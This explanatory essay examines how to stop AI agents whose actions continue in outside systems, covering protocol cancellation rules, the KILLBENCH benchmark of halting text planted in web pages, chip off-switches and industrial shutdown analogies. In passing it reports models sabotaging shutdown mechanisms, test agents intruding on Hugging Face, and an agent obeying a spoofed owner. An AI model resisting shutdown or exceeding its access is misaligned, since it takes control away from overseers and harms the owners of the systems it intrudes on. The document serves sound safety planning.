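# Emergency stops for outside systems that an AI agent can reach

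## What a kill switch stops and what it leaves running

An AI agent consists of an AI model, the program that carries out the model's requests, and the credentials (passwords and digital keys) that let the program use accounts and services. The agent's deployer is the organisation that puts it to work and gives it access. A deployer might use an agent to pay suppliers, answer customers or run software, and much of this work happens in systems that someone else owns, such as a bank's payment network, a cloud provider's computers, a mail service or, occasionally, an industrial plant. A third-party system is one that the agent can act on but the deployer does not own or run. Its operator is whoever runs it from day to day and can change its state.

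A kill switch is a means, prepared in advance, of halting a system's operation by one command or act. The idea comes from industry. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) lists emergency-stop buttons, dead-man's controls and the rods that shut down a nuclear reactor, and points out that in each case the ability to halt the process belongs to its surroundings and not to the process itself. An AI agent can likewise be stopped without its cooperation if the switch is well placed. Unlike a lathe that loses power, though, a stopped agent may leave work running elsewhere. It may already have sent orders to a bank and a cloud provider, and the deployer's switch is not connected to either.

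### The model, the program and the outside system

A language model produces text. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that when a user asks a model to send an email, the model only emits a request, and the message leaves only if the program that holds the mail account executes that request. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, states the same rule: "The model never runs anything on its own."

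The work proceeds in rounds. The deployer's program sends the model a task and a list of available operations, called tools. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and gives details such as an account number and an amount. The program runs the operation, returns the result to the model, and receives either another request or a final answer. The deployer's program runs most tools, but Anthropic's servers run a few, including web search and code execution, and can complete several rounds before the deployer's program receives anything. The work may therefore be running on two firms' machines, and the deployer can shut down only its own.

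An agentic system can have more parts than these. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six national cyber agencies wrote together, also lists memory, outside data sources and planning routines, and notes that some agents create sub-agents for particular tasks. A kill switch would have to halt each sub-agent as well.

This division of labour between the model and the program determines where a kill switch can go. Telling the model to stop is unreliable. Lee and colleagues planted halting messages in web pages that agents visited during harmful tasks, and arranged the test so that every agent that had not already refused the task would read the message. Even so, the messages worked only some of the time, their success varied strongly between models, and all of them also halted agents doing harmless tasks. Perez cites an experiment by Schlatter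 and colleagues, with more than one hundred thousand trials on thirteen models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly instructed to allow it. These laboratory tests are artificial, and Perez concedes that nobody has real-world rates, but a planner does not need the rates to choose a control that works without the model's cooperation. The program is conventional software, so revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will stop it whatever the model writes, provided the agent cannot alter those controls.

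### What continues after the halt

Suppose a kitchen equipment wholesaler gives an AI agent free access to the systems in its accounts office. This is plausible, since the Australian Signals Directorate describes a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contract files. On a Tuesday morning, the agent does three things.

- At the bank, it schedules a payment of £18,000 to a supplier for six o'clock on Friday morning.
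- At 10:40 it starts a job with the cloud provider that copies four years of customer invoices into a folder open to anyone who has the link. The job needs nine hours.
- In the mail service, it sets a rule that forwards every message containing the word "invoice" to an outside bookkeeper, and gets the bookkeeper's address wrong by one letter.

At 11:20 an accountant notices that the supplier's bank details came from a suspicious email. The office manager decides to stop the agent and ends the program within a minute. No further requests leave the office.

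All three effects continue. The bank has a valid order in its own queue and will pay on Friday whether or not the agent still exists. The cloud provider's machines have the whole job and will run it until 19:40. The forwarding rule has no end date, so it will still be sending out invoices next month.

The payment, the job and the rule continue in different ways, which affects what to deal with first. The payment has harmed nobody yet and can still be cancelled for almost three days. The job exposes more customers every hour. The rule leaks each message that arrives, and because it is a setting, a search for running processes would find the job but miss the rule. What continues also depends on how the agent set up the work. If the program had sent the invoices to the cloud one at a time, the halt at 11:21 would have left the job with no more invoices to process.

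A residual effect is anything that continues or remains after the halt. Perez writes that "Pending actions continue; completed changes remain." Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, lists work that the agent has delegated to another agent, actions it has scheduled, programs it has launched, and saved instructions, shared memory or altered configurations that still influence other software. Lu adds that the halt itself can cause damage. A program may wait for a regular signal from the agent and start a task when the signal stops, so somebody has to disable that task before stopping the agent.

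Lu writes about test environments, where the evaluators own most of what surrounds the agent. Their shutdown controller can look up each task in a protected record and cancel it. The wholesaler has no such controller inside the bank. Even in Lu's setting, shutdown cannot necessarily undo a change the agent has already made to another organisation's system.

GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a similar small case from Australia, in which an AI assistant using a gym's booking system reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it. Switching the assistant off would not have restored the customer's place.

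### Four acts that people call stopping

"Stop the agent" can mean halting the agent, revoking its access, isolating or halting the outside system, or reversing what the agent did there. Different people have the power to do each.

Halting the agent means ending its program or cutting off the model that the program consults. The deployer can normally end the program, as can the cloud operator if the program runs on rented servers. The model provider can stop the model from answering. Perez finds a gap at each point where a halt is possible: if the model stops answering, the program keeps running with requests already issued; if the program's server goes down, somebody can restart the program elsewhere; and if the power goes out, the logs that would show what happened may be lost.

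Revocation means withdrawing a credential so that the system that accepts it refuses further requests. The deployer's administrator or that system's operator can usually do this. Unlike ending the program, revocation also works against a copy running somewhere nobody has thought to look. It has to cover every credential the agent holds, because a program that loses one tool may reach the same end through another. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency warns government bodies about "lingering access" when they are slow to shut agents down securely, and some credentials keep working until they expire. Revocation also doesn't withdraw requests that have already been accepted, such as the wholesaler's payment order, which the bank accepted on Tuesday morning.

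Isolating an outside system cuts its connections but leaves it running, while halting it ends its operation. Both are under the operator's control. A deployer can do only what the operator lets customers do to their own part of the system, so the wholesaler can suspend its cloud account but not the cloud. Finer controls make a stop much less disruptive. If the operator lets a customer end one job, the customer doesn't have to suspend the account and everything else in it.

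Reversal means undoing what the agent did, such as cancelling the order, deleting the copies or removing the rule. The deployer can do this for as long as the outside system permits it. After that, only the operator can, and later perhaps only whoever received the money or the data. Some effects are irreversible. The Digital Transformation Agency's standard for agentic AI also separates these acts, listing kill switches, rollback and secure decommissioning as different mechanisms. The acts apply to the wholesaler as follows.

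| | Halt the agent | Revoke its access | Isolate or halt the outside system | Reverse the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can normally do it | Deployer, cloud operator or model provider | Deployer's administrator, or the operator that accepts the credential | Operator; deployer only within its own account | Deployer at first; later the operator or the recipient, or nobody |
| Payment due on Friday | Goes out | Goes out | Freezing the bank account holds it back, along with the wages | Cancel before Friday; afterwards, ask for the money back |
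| Cloud job | Runs until 19:40 | Runs on, unless it needs the agent's credential to read the invoices | Ending the job is enough; suspending the account ends all other work there too | Delete the copies; anything that strangers have downloaded is gone |
| Forwarding rule | Keeps forwarding | Keeps forwarding | Suspending the mailbox ends it, and the office's mail with it | Delete the rule; messages already sent stay sent |

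The measures in the first two columns are what most people picture as a "kill switch", but in this example they stop almost nothing that has already begun. They are worth taking at once anyway, because an agent that is still running could schedule a second payment while the office cancels the first.

### Latency, safe state and fallback

Stop latency is the time from the decision to stop until the last harmful action is refused or ends. The office manager ended the program in under a minute, but if mail keeps leaking until an administrator finds the forwarding rule at four o'clock on Thursday, the latency is nearly 53 hours, not one minute. This doesn't include the time it takes to notice the problem, which can be long. In the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement scenario, an intruder approves payments under the agent's trusted identity, and the logs look legitimate, which delays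 detection.

A safe state is a condition in which a halted system causes no further harm and can be left alone. At 11:21 the wholesaler is not in a safe state, although no part of the agent is running. It reaches one once it has cancelled the payment, ended the job, closed the public folder, deleted the rule and revoked the credentials. The EU's AI Act requires a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings a high-risk system to a halt in a safe state, but Perez points out that it doesn't define the term. For an agent, the definition has to cover the outside systems, or it will count a state as safe while invoices are still going out.

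Someone also has to check whether the stop actually produced the safe state. Lu proposes an independent verifier, separate from the agent and from the software that carried out the stop, which looks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. When the danger is immediate, this check comes after the stop and must not delay it. The result covers only what the verifier checked. This is a serious limit for the wholesaler, because the bank holds the evidence about the payment and the mail service holds the evidence about the rule, so a verifier without access to both can confirm very little.

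A fallback keeps a service going while the normal system is halted. For the wholesaler, it could be two clerks and a printed list of suppliers. Where a service must not lapse, Lu has a trusted replacement take over before the agent stops. This increases latency, and the agent can still act during the handover. An accounts office can skip the handover and pay its suppliers a day late.

### The two questions for any plan

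Anyone planning an emergency stop has to ask what stop exists for each system the agent can reach, and when using it is worth the loss of service. Saul (2026), who heads the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, similarly advises teams preparing for AI incidents to build a decision tree that shows what they can isolate without breaking production and what they would lose by doing nothing.

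There is some evidence that often no stop is available. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening, no stop took place. Where a stop had been possible but was absent, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical capacity to be stopped, while for informational and economic harms the legal authority was mostly missing. Because these are machine-coded reports of incidents, they cannot give a rate for AI systems at large. They do suggest that deployers of agents should check that a technical means of stopping them exists before debating who may use it.

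Deciding whether to use a stop means weighing two possible mistakes: a false stop, which halts something when there was no danger, and a missed stop, which fails to halt something when there was. The wholesaler can cancel the one payment and accept a late delivery. Freezing the bank account on Tuesday would block that payment but also the staff's wages, and if the supplier's new bank details turn out to be genuine, the firm will have missed a payroll for nothing. The firm needs to decide beforehand who has stop authority (the recognised right to order that particular halt) and what trigger (evidence or a measured condition) would justify it.

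## Why no single stop command works on every system

No single stop command exists that every system an agent has used would accept and obey. If one did, the wholesaler could have sent it at 11:21 on Tuesday and ended the payment, the copying job and the forwarding rule together. Outside systems accept different commands, a sender cannot always find out whether a command arrived, and nothing can recall an action that is already complete. A command that every system obeyed would also be very valuable to an attacker. Better engineering would remove only some of these obstacles.

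### What the current protocols require

Two open standards come closest to giving systems a common way to stop. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent hand a task to another that a different firm may run. MCP's fifth version appeared on 28 July 2026, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million downloads a month of MCP's programming libraries. In both standards, "must" marks a requirement, "should" marks a recommendation that a developer can set aside for good reason, and "may" marks a free choice.

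In MCP, the client is the deployer's side and the server is the program that offers a tool. The server is often a small adapter in front of a bank's or mail firm's own system. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), a client that no longer wants a request sends a notice with the request's number or, over the web, closes the connection. The server should then stop the work and send no answer. It may ignore the notice if it

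- does not recognise the request,
- has already finished it, or
- cannot cancel it.

A server must treat a dropped web connection as a cancellation, so a deployer who ends the agent's program also cancels any request that is still open.

The notice gets no reply, however, so silence could mean that the server obeyed it or that the server never received it and is still working. The client should ignore any late answer, although that answer may be the only sign that the work finished. A deployer who wants to know what its stop achieved should have the program log late answers before discarding them.

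Even a server designed to honor stop commands may be unable to carry one out. The Model Context Protocol's library for the Ruby programming language sets a signal that a long-running tool has to check for, rather than ending the tool's code by force. If the tool's author left out the check, the tool runs to the end and the library only withholds the result. On older connections, the library can also send a request and its cancellation over separate connections, and the cancellation may arrive first. The server can ignore the cancellation because it has no record of the request yet, then carry out the request when it arrives. In both cases, the caller's program reports the call as cancelled.

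Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* sets separate rules for long jobs. The server decides whether to turn a request into a task. If it does, it returns an ID that the client can use to check progress or cancel. The server must acknowledge a cancellation, but it "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still show as "working" after the acknowledgement and may finish normally. Because the acknowledgement does not show that the work has stopped, the deployer has to keep checking the task until it reaches a final status.

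The current rule at least makes the status more informative. Model Context Protocol's *Class CancelMcpTaskRequestParams*, a reference page for the C# library, describes an earlier experimental rule that required the receiver to mark the task as cancelled but only recommended that it try to stop the work. A task could therefore have been marked as cancelled while the work continued.

To cancel a task, the deployer also needs its number. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, notes that the July 2026 version dropped the command for listing tasks. If the only copy of the numbers is lost with the agent's program, the deployer can no longer use the protocol to find out what is still running or cancel it. The numbers should be stored where the halt won't erase them.

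A2A is more helpful because a client can list its tasks by status and send a cancel command that returns the task's updated state. The protocol's first stable version dates from March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. According to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the receiving server attempts to cancel the task, but "success is not guaranteed". The server can return an error if the task has already ended, and it may not support cancellation at the task's current stage. The list covers only tasks that the client's credential lets it see, so a deployer that revokes the agent's credential first may lose both the list and the cancel command.

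A2A also treats the other agent as opaque, so the client sees neither its tools nor its internal state. Suppose the wholesaler's agent had passed its purchasing to another firm's agent, which had then ordered from three suppliers. Cancelling the purchasing task would not reveal those orders. Google Cloud's *Method* reference says only that developers should expect no more updates about the task if the agent supports cancelling, and the work can continue after the updates end.

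Other interfaces assign the decision to cancel differently. Under the Agent Client Protocol, which links code editors to coding agents, a receiver that doesn't cancel a request sends its normal response, so the sender learns that the request wasn't cancelled. Anduril's *Cancel task* documents a defence company's interface, where the system immediately cancels a task that has not yet been sent. Once a task has been sent, the agent that received it decides whether cancelling is possible and can reject the request with an explanation.

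All these rules govern messages between programs, but the wholesaler also needs to stop the actions those messages started. The request to schedule the £18,000 payment probably took a second. The server completed it on Tuesday morning, so there is no request left to cancel through MCP, even though the money will not move until Friday. To cancel the payment, the wholesaler has to make a new request through the bank's cancellation function, if the bank has one and the adapter offers it. The cloud provider and the mail service each need a different command.

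### A stop that may not have arrived

Even if every system accepted the same command, the sender would still have to know whether it arrived, which is harder than it seems. The standard illustration is the Two Generals problem, which Eralp Akkoyunlu and two colleagues first described in 1975 as a story about gangsters. Jim Gray gave it its current name in 1978.

Two generals camp on opposite sides of an enemy town. They win if they attack together, and either one loses if he attacks alone. They can communicate only by sending a messenger across the valley between them, where the enemy may catch him. General A sends word to attack at dawn, but will not move until he knows that B has received it. B sends a confirmation. But A will stay in camp if the confirmation doesn't arrive, so B wants A to confirm that he received it.

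No number of further messages solves this. Suppose some exchange of messages did guarantee a joint attack, and take the shortest one that does. Its last message might not arrive. The general who sent it hears nothing more, so he can't tell whether it arrived and attacks either way. Since the plan guarantees a joint attack, the other general must also attack either way. The generals could therefore drop that message and still be guaranteed a joint attack, which contradicts the assumption that the exchange was the shortest. The argument fails only for an exchange with no messages, and then B never learns that A wants to attack.

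A deployer sending a stop has an easier problem than the generals, because it doesn't have to do anything risky at the same moment. It can repeat the command until it receives a confirmation, and a truthful confirmation shows that the stop arrived. Without a confirmation, the deployer can't tell whether the stop arrived. Suppose each message has a 10% chance of being lost, and the receiver confirms every stop it gets. When the deployer sends one stop, there is a 10% chance that the stop is lost and a 9% chance (90% of 10%) that it arrives but the confirmation is lost. If the deployer hears nothing, the chance that the stop arrived is therefore 9 in 19, or about 47%.

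If one in ten messages is lost, sending the stop command five times cuts the chance of losing every copy to one in 100,000, provided the losses are independent. A cut cable would lose all five. The command must also set a state, such as "off". If it toggles between on and off, the second copy restarts what the first one stopped.

The generals' problem applies in full when the deployer wants to start a fallback. Suppose the agent has also queued the staff's wages, and the manager tells the bank to drop that order so that the clerks can pay everyone by hand, but the bank's system doesn't respond. If the clerks pay while the order is still in the queue, the staff are paid twice, and if they wait when the bank has already dropped it, nobody is paid. A phone call will usually resolve this, because it uses a separate link and reaches a person who can check the queue, so the plan should include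 the bank's number.

### Cutting off a silent machine

Operators of server clusters, groups of machines that share work, routinely face this problem and have a remedy for it. Suppose machines A and B share a disk that holds a database, and only A may write to it. The machines exchange a signal every second or so. If A's signals stop arriving, B can't detect whether A has crashed or the link has failed. If B takes over while A is still writing, the two machines overwrite each other's records and corrupt the database.

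The remedy is fencing, which means that before B takes over, it orders a device that A doesn't control to shut A out. The device may be a remote power switch that cuts A's electricity, or the disk system, which then rejects A's writes. The switch or disk system confirms that A is shut out, so B no longer needs an answer from A. If the switch doesn't answer either, cluster software normally keeps B from taking over, and the service stays down until somebody investigates.

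The generals' argument still holds, but instead of relying on an unreliable check of whether A has stopped, fencing sends an order to a nearby device that seldom fails. This works because the same organisation owns the cluster, the power switch and the disk.

A deployer can fence its own servers in this way, and can usually order a cloud provider to power off machines it rents, but it can't power off the bank. The closest it can get is revocation, which makes the bank reject the agent's requests much as the disk rejects A's writes, but does not cancel orders the bank has already accepted. Even if the deployer could cut the bank's power, doing so would interrupt every other customer's payments, and the wholesaler's order would probably still be in the queue when the power came back.

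### Completed actions

A stop command can prevent only what hasn't happened yet, and how much that is varies by system. Suppose a perfect universal command had reached all three of the wholesaler's systems at 11:21. It would have stopped the whole payment, which was not due for almost 67 hours. The copying job had been running for 41 minutes of its nine hours. At a steady pace, it had already exposed about one thirteenth of the invoices, and the command would have kept the rest from being exposed. The command would not have recalled any of the mail that the forwarding rule had already sent.

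Adding an "undo" to the command doesn't help much, because undoing is different for each action. Since the 1980s, database designers have handled long processes by pairing each step with a second step that offsets it, such as a refund for a charge. Someone who understands the first step has to write the second in advance. Even then, a refund works only if the merchant has the money, and no second step can offset an email that the wrong person has read.

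### A universal stop as a target

Safety controllers in industrial plants, which can shut down a whole process, come closest to a universal stop. They are separate from the computers that run the plant day to day, and they act when pressure or temperature passes a limit. In 2017, attackers reached Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia.

The attackers controlled a workstation that could program the controllers. Each controller has a physical key switch that can block reprogramming, but staff had left the key in the position that allows it. The attackers' software, later known as Triton, imitated the manufacturer's programming tool and loaded its own code into the controllers. In August an internal check failed, and the controllers shut down the plant, as designed. The investigation that followed uncovered the software. The security firm FireEye,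 which made the case public that December, judged with moderate confidence that the attackers had caused the shutdown by accident while developing a way to do physical damage. In 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian state research institute over the attack.

Someone who takes over an emergency stop can use it to halt a healthy system, or quietly disable it so that it fails in a real emergency. The Triton attackers affected one plant, where they appear to have triggered the stop while trying to disable it. If banks, cloud providers and mail services all obeyed one stop command, anyone who stole the means of sending it could halt all of them.

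Restricting who can send the command reduces this risk but slows the stop. Perez uses an escalator's emergency button as an example of the opposite choice. Anyone present may press it without permission, which makes it quick but also lets people press it without cause and perhaps injure riders. This is tolerable because a wrongful press stops only one escalator. Triton is a reason to keep stops separate, so that one theft or mistake halts only one system. It is not a reason to do without emergency stops, and the plant's controllers did eventually fail safely.

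### Text that makes an agent halt

Three mechanisms come closer to being general because they act on the agent, or on the model behind it, and so don't depend on the commands of any outside system.

The first is text in the agent's surroundings. A website's operator can put text on its own pages that leads a visiting agent to stop, without needing to know whose agent it is. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As Perez recounts, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion with its own defences without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, Hugging Face could not have known which deployer to call.

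Lee and colleagues built the KILLBENCH benchmark to measure how well such text works. It contains 550 harmful tasks of eight types, such as collecting personal data or probing a site for weaknesses, on seven mock websites. The researchers ran four standard models in three set-ups each, and a fifth model, with its safety training removed, in a separate set-up. They put the halting text on the second page that each agent opened. Their main measure excludes agents that refused before reaching the text and counts how many of the rest halted as soon as they reached it, before doing anything harmful.

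| Halting text | Average halt rate | Harmless tasks that an agent still completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 78.66% |
| Text from an automated search | 47.1% | 22.00% |
| Handwritten command | 46.3% | 0.80% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.60% |
| Computer-optimised string of characters | 3.7% | 48.39% |

The best combination of text, model and set-up reached a halt rate of 98.11%, so this kind of stop is possible, but the averages are too low for a planner to rely on it. Results varied about fivefold between models, so success with one model is weak evidence of success with another. The halt rate for the text from the automated search fell to 16.4% when an agent's own instructions included an advance warning to ignore such text.

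The last column, which Lee and colleagues measured only on GPT-5.2, shows the larger problem. A shop that put the handwritten command on every page would stop nearly all of its customers' legitimate agents. The researchers suggest placing the text only where harm is concentrated, such as on payment forms and bulk exports. Anyone who can post a product review could also try to stop other people's agents by planting halting text in it.

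Even these rates are optimistic for real use, where an agent may never open the page or may drop the text when processing it. The researchers ran each combination once, tested only web agents, and did not check whether the harmful tasks would have succeeded. An agent that reads the text and halts still leaves its earlier work in place, including the payment due on Friday.

### Off-switches in chips

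Large models run on specialised chips, so turning those chips off remotely could stop a model without its cooperation. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a chip that works only with a valid licence. Thousands of small circuits across the chip each check the licence's cryptographic signature, so an attacker with physical access would have to defeat many of them. Each licence also has to match a fresh random number from the chip, so nobody can record an old licence and reuse it.

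This design largely avoids the generals' problem. The authority doesn't have to get a stop message through, because it can stop issuing licences, and a licence that fails to arrive has the same effect as a refusal. Shorter licences reduce the delay in stopping but make false stops more likely. A chip with a day-long licence can run for up to a day after the decision to stop, while with five-minute licences, a six-minute network fault shuts down every chip that depends on that link.

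No planner can yet use a stop switch built into chips. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded the technical readiness of many ways to restrict AI. They gave hardware-based controls on chip use the lowest grade, which means that a measure has no working prototype or that important parts of it are still undefined. Chips already in use would also lack the new circuits, so for years the switch would cover only part of the world's supply.

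### Shutting down data centres

Barnett and colleagues give data-centre-level controls, including shutting a data centre down, their top grade, meaning that they see no technological hurdle, though they call their grades preliminary. They are writing about governments that want to halt dangerous AI development worldwide, which is a much bigger aim than stopping one agent. Whether a government may legally order a shutdown is a separate question.

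Shutting down data centres to stop one agent requires finding every site that can run its model. A provider may serve the same model from several data centres, and providers commonly design their services to survive the loss of one, so a request that fails at one site may succeed at another. Barnett and colleagues rate the task of deciding which data centres need monitoring as only moderately ready, and controls on consumer computers, which can run smaller models, as barely ready. Shutting down every site would also cut off all the model's other users.

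Off-switches in chips and data-centre shutdowns can halt a model when nothing else will, which might be decisive against an agent that keeps finding new ways to act. Neither would have solved the wholesaler's problems on Tuesday. The bank's payment queue and the mail service's forwarding rule run on ordinary computers, and neither they nor the copying job need AI chips. A data-centre shutdown would end the copying job only if it was running in the same building as the model. Even then, the public folder could reappear, with the invoices still in it, when the power came back.

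The steps for reaching a safe state also differ between the bank, the cloud and the mail service, so a single command can't specify them. Someone has to work out the steps for each system and have access to the commands that carry them out.

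## When stopping a system is more dangerous than letting it run

At about 22:50 on 5 July 2013, a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil stopped for the night at Nantes, Quebec. The track there slopes down to the town of Lac-Mégantic, about seven miles away. The engineer, who was working alone, held the train with hand brakes, which stay on without power once tightened, and air brakes, which need compressed air. He left the lead locomotive running to supply it and shut down the other four.

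The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* gives the sequence that followed.

- The engineer set hand brakes on seven vehicles at the front and on none of the tank cars. He tested them with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so the test could not show whether the hand brakes would hold the train alone.
- At 23:40 someone reported a fire on the lead locomotive. Firefighters used its emergency fuel cut-off, which stopped the engine and put the fire out, and then switched off the electrical breakers in the cab. Both steps followed railway instructions.
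- The railway could not reach an employee who knew locomotives, so it sent a track foreman. He and the firefighters reported to the traffic controller and left.
- With no engine running, air slowly leaked from the brakes. At about 01:00 the train began to roll.
- At about 01:15, after reaching 65 mph, it derailed near the centre of Lac-Mégantic. The oil burned and exploded, killing 47 people and destroying 40 buildings.

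Shutting down the burning locomotive stopped the fire but also cut off the air supply to the brakes holding the train on the hill. For about an hour, the train was silent and seemed safe to leave. Letting the locomotive burn was not an acceptable alternative, but starting one of the others or setting enough hand brakes could have kept the train in place.

The same mistake nearly happened again that night. The locomotives had separated from the tank cars and stopped on an uphill slope beyond the town. About an hour and a half later, while rescuers were evacuating residents, the front locomotives rolled back towards the centre and hit the ones behind. Railway officials tightened the hand brakes at about 03:30. Perez notes that Canada's new rules after the accident concerned how to secure a stopped train, and included a ban on leaving loaded tank cars of dangerous goods unattended on a main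 track.

An AI agent can have the same role as that compressor. If it tops up a prepaid account every evening, the service it pays for will continue after the agent stops only until the balance runs out.

### Four kinds of stop

Perez distinguishes four kinds of stop by what makes each one difficult.

| Kind of stop | Typical case | What makes it difficult | What prompts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Escalator | Little, though a sudden halt can throw riders | A hazard that anyone nearby can see |
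| Sequenced | Chemical plant | An abrupt halt can cause the accident it was meant to prevent | Instrument readings beyond set limits |
| Networked | Railway | Other trains share the track | Reports that have to reach the driver and controllers |
| Agentic AI | An agent acting through outside systems | Halting one part leaves others running, and the agent may work around the halt | Mostly the firm's own judgement, on evidence the agent may have corrupted |

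A railway and a chemical plant are hard to stop in different ways, so the table is not a simple ranking. An agent can combine both difficulties, because its work may need to be wound down in a particular order and several organisations may have to cooperate. The instruction to stop also has to come from someone entitled to give it. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator's rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

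When a stop is simple, hesitating is usually more dangerous than using it. In February 2026, a man fell on an escalator at Davis station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit worker stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. Warnings about unsafe stops should therefore name the systems they apply to, because a general warning would make people slower to use safe stops.

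### Stop categories for machines

Perez describes two ways to stop an escalator: a "glide stop" for routine halts, which slows the steps gently over a distance of up to five feet, and an emergency stop, which takes effect at once. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, makes a similar distinction for machinery in general, defining three stop categories according to when the moving parts lose power.

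- **Category 0** cuts the power immediately, and the parts coast or fall to rest.
- **Category 1** keeps the power on while the machine brings itself to rest under control, then cuts it.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to rest in the same controlled way but leaves the power on.

Cutting the power first can prolong the danger or create a new one. A heavy saw blade may spin for minutes after its motor loses power, whereas a powered brake can stop it in seconds. A crane that lifts scrap with an electromagnet would drop its load if it lost power. A category 2 stop suits a robot arm that has to hold a part in mid-air between tasks, but the standard doesn't accept it as an emergency stop because a fault could set the arm moving again.

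Aviation regulators have made the same exception for systems already in motion. When the United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, the order took effect immediately, but Perez notes that it allowed planes already in the air to continue to their next planned landing.

These categories apply reasonably well to an agent. Suppose the wholesaler's agent is raising the prices of 2,000 products, and somebody ends the program after 900. The shop now sells at a mixture of old and new prices. A stop modelled on category 1 would finish the list or restore the old prices, and then revoke the agent's access. The program should finish or reverse the price changes without calling the model, and a separate control should revoke access after a fixed time even if the program hasn't finished. Pausing an agent while its credentials are still valid resembles category 2. This is convenient for a routine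 check but unsafe if an intruder may have taken over the agent.

### Shutting down a chemical plant in order

A chemical process can become more dangerous after its equipment stops, because the material inside keeps reacting. Perez explains that a running plant controls heat, pressure and reactive material, and that an abrupt halt may release them.

Suppose two liquids react in a vessel and give off heat. One pump feeds in one of the liquids, a stirrer mixes them, and another pump runs cold water through a jacket around the vessel. Cutting power to the whole unit stops the feed, which helps, but also stops the stirrer and the cooling pump. The liquids already in the vessel keep reacting and get hotter. Many reactions run roughly twice as fast for every 10°C rise, so the heat builds up faster and faster, and the vessel may burst.

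A safer shutdown takes the steps in order:

1. Close the feed valve, so that no more material enters.
2. Keep stirring and cooling until the material in the vessel has finished reacting.
3. Release the pressure through equipment that captures or burns the gas.
4. Turn off the stirrer, and turn off the cooling once the temperature stays steady without it.

Plants don't rely on a person to remember this. Perez lists several layers of protection, starting with the operator's response to an alarm. If that fails, safety controllers like those targeted in the Triton attack shut the process down, and behind them are relief valves and physical containment. In a common design, a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards its safe state, because a spring pushes each valve to its safer position. A feed valve closes, for example, and a cooling valve opens. Someone had to decide on the safer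 position for each valve separately. The deployer of an agent likewise has to decide, for each connection, whether the system at the other end should carry on, hold or cancel when the agent stops communicating.

Because the sequence of steps in a shutdown matters, US law requires a court that halts a workplace operation over an imminent danger to let people end the work "in a safe and orderly manner". Federal rules assign emergency shutdown to qualified operators, and California also gives every refinery employee the right to recommend a shutdown.

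The sequence doesn't help if nobody recognises that it is needed. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, high-pressure alarms sounded in the early hours of 15 November 2014. The cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, but the staff blamed a familiar problem with condensed liquid in a vent pipe. The release of the chemical killed four workers.

### Heat that continues after a reactor stops

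A nuclear reactor needs support for much longer. Control rods end the chain reaction within seconds, but the reaction has left unstable atoms in the fuel, and these go on releasing heat as they decay. No switch can turn this decay heat off. Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner published an approximation in 1948 that still serves for rough estimates:

P / P₀ = 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

P₀ is the reactor's heat output before shutdown, P is its heat output t seconds afterwards, and T is the number of seconds it had been running. For a reactor that had produced 3,000 megawatts (MW) of heat for a year, the formula gives these figures.

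| Time after shutdown | Share of full power | Heat still produced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.4% | 190 MW |
| 1 minute | 2.7% | 81 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 32 MW |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 14 MW |
| 1 week | 0.25% | 8 MW |

More detailed methods give somewhat higher values for the first hours. Even with the lower values used here, the heat would boil away about 50 tonnes of water per hour after one hour, and more than 20 tonnes per hour after a day. The cooling and its power supply have to keep running throughout.

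At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the three running reactors shut down automatically when an earthquake struck on 11 March 2011. A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. The earthquake also cut the plant's connection to the grid, so diesel generators took over. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the plant and disabled most of the generators. The shutdown had worked, but the site lost cooling, and all three reactor cores melted in the following days.

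### Why a railway alarm may not brake the train

Stopping one train can endanger the people on another, because a following driver may come round a bend and find the line blocked. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules required the guard of a stopped train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box sooner. On the way he clipped small explosive charges to the rail to warn the next driver. Crews can now clip a wire across the rails instead, which makes the signalling system treat that stretch of line as occupied and turn the signals protecting it to danger.

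Passenger alarms have changed too. In 1933 the label beside the handle told passengers to pull it to stop the train. On the modern carriages that Perez describes, the alarm still applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop or carry on to the next platform. If smoke is filling a carriage in a tunnel, braking at once would leave the passengers in the smoke, perhaps with no way out except onto the track. Carrying on for a few more minutes would bring them to a platform where they could get off.

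The weakness of this arrangement is that passengers may think nobody has heard them. In 2013, an electrical fault filled a London Underground carriage with smoke at Holland Park station. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and could not open the doors. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out between the carriages onto the track. In a similar incident at Clapham Common in 2023, about 100 of an estimated 500 passengers got themselves out. The alarms had worked both times, but nobody had told the passengers.

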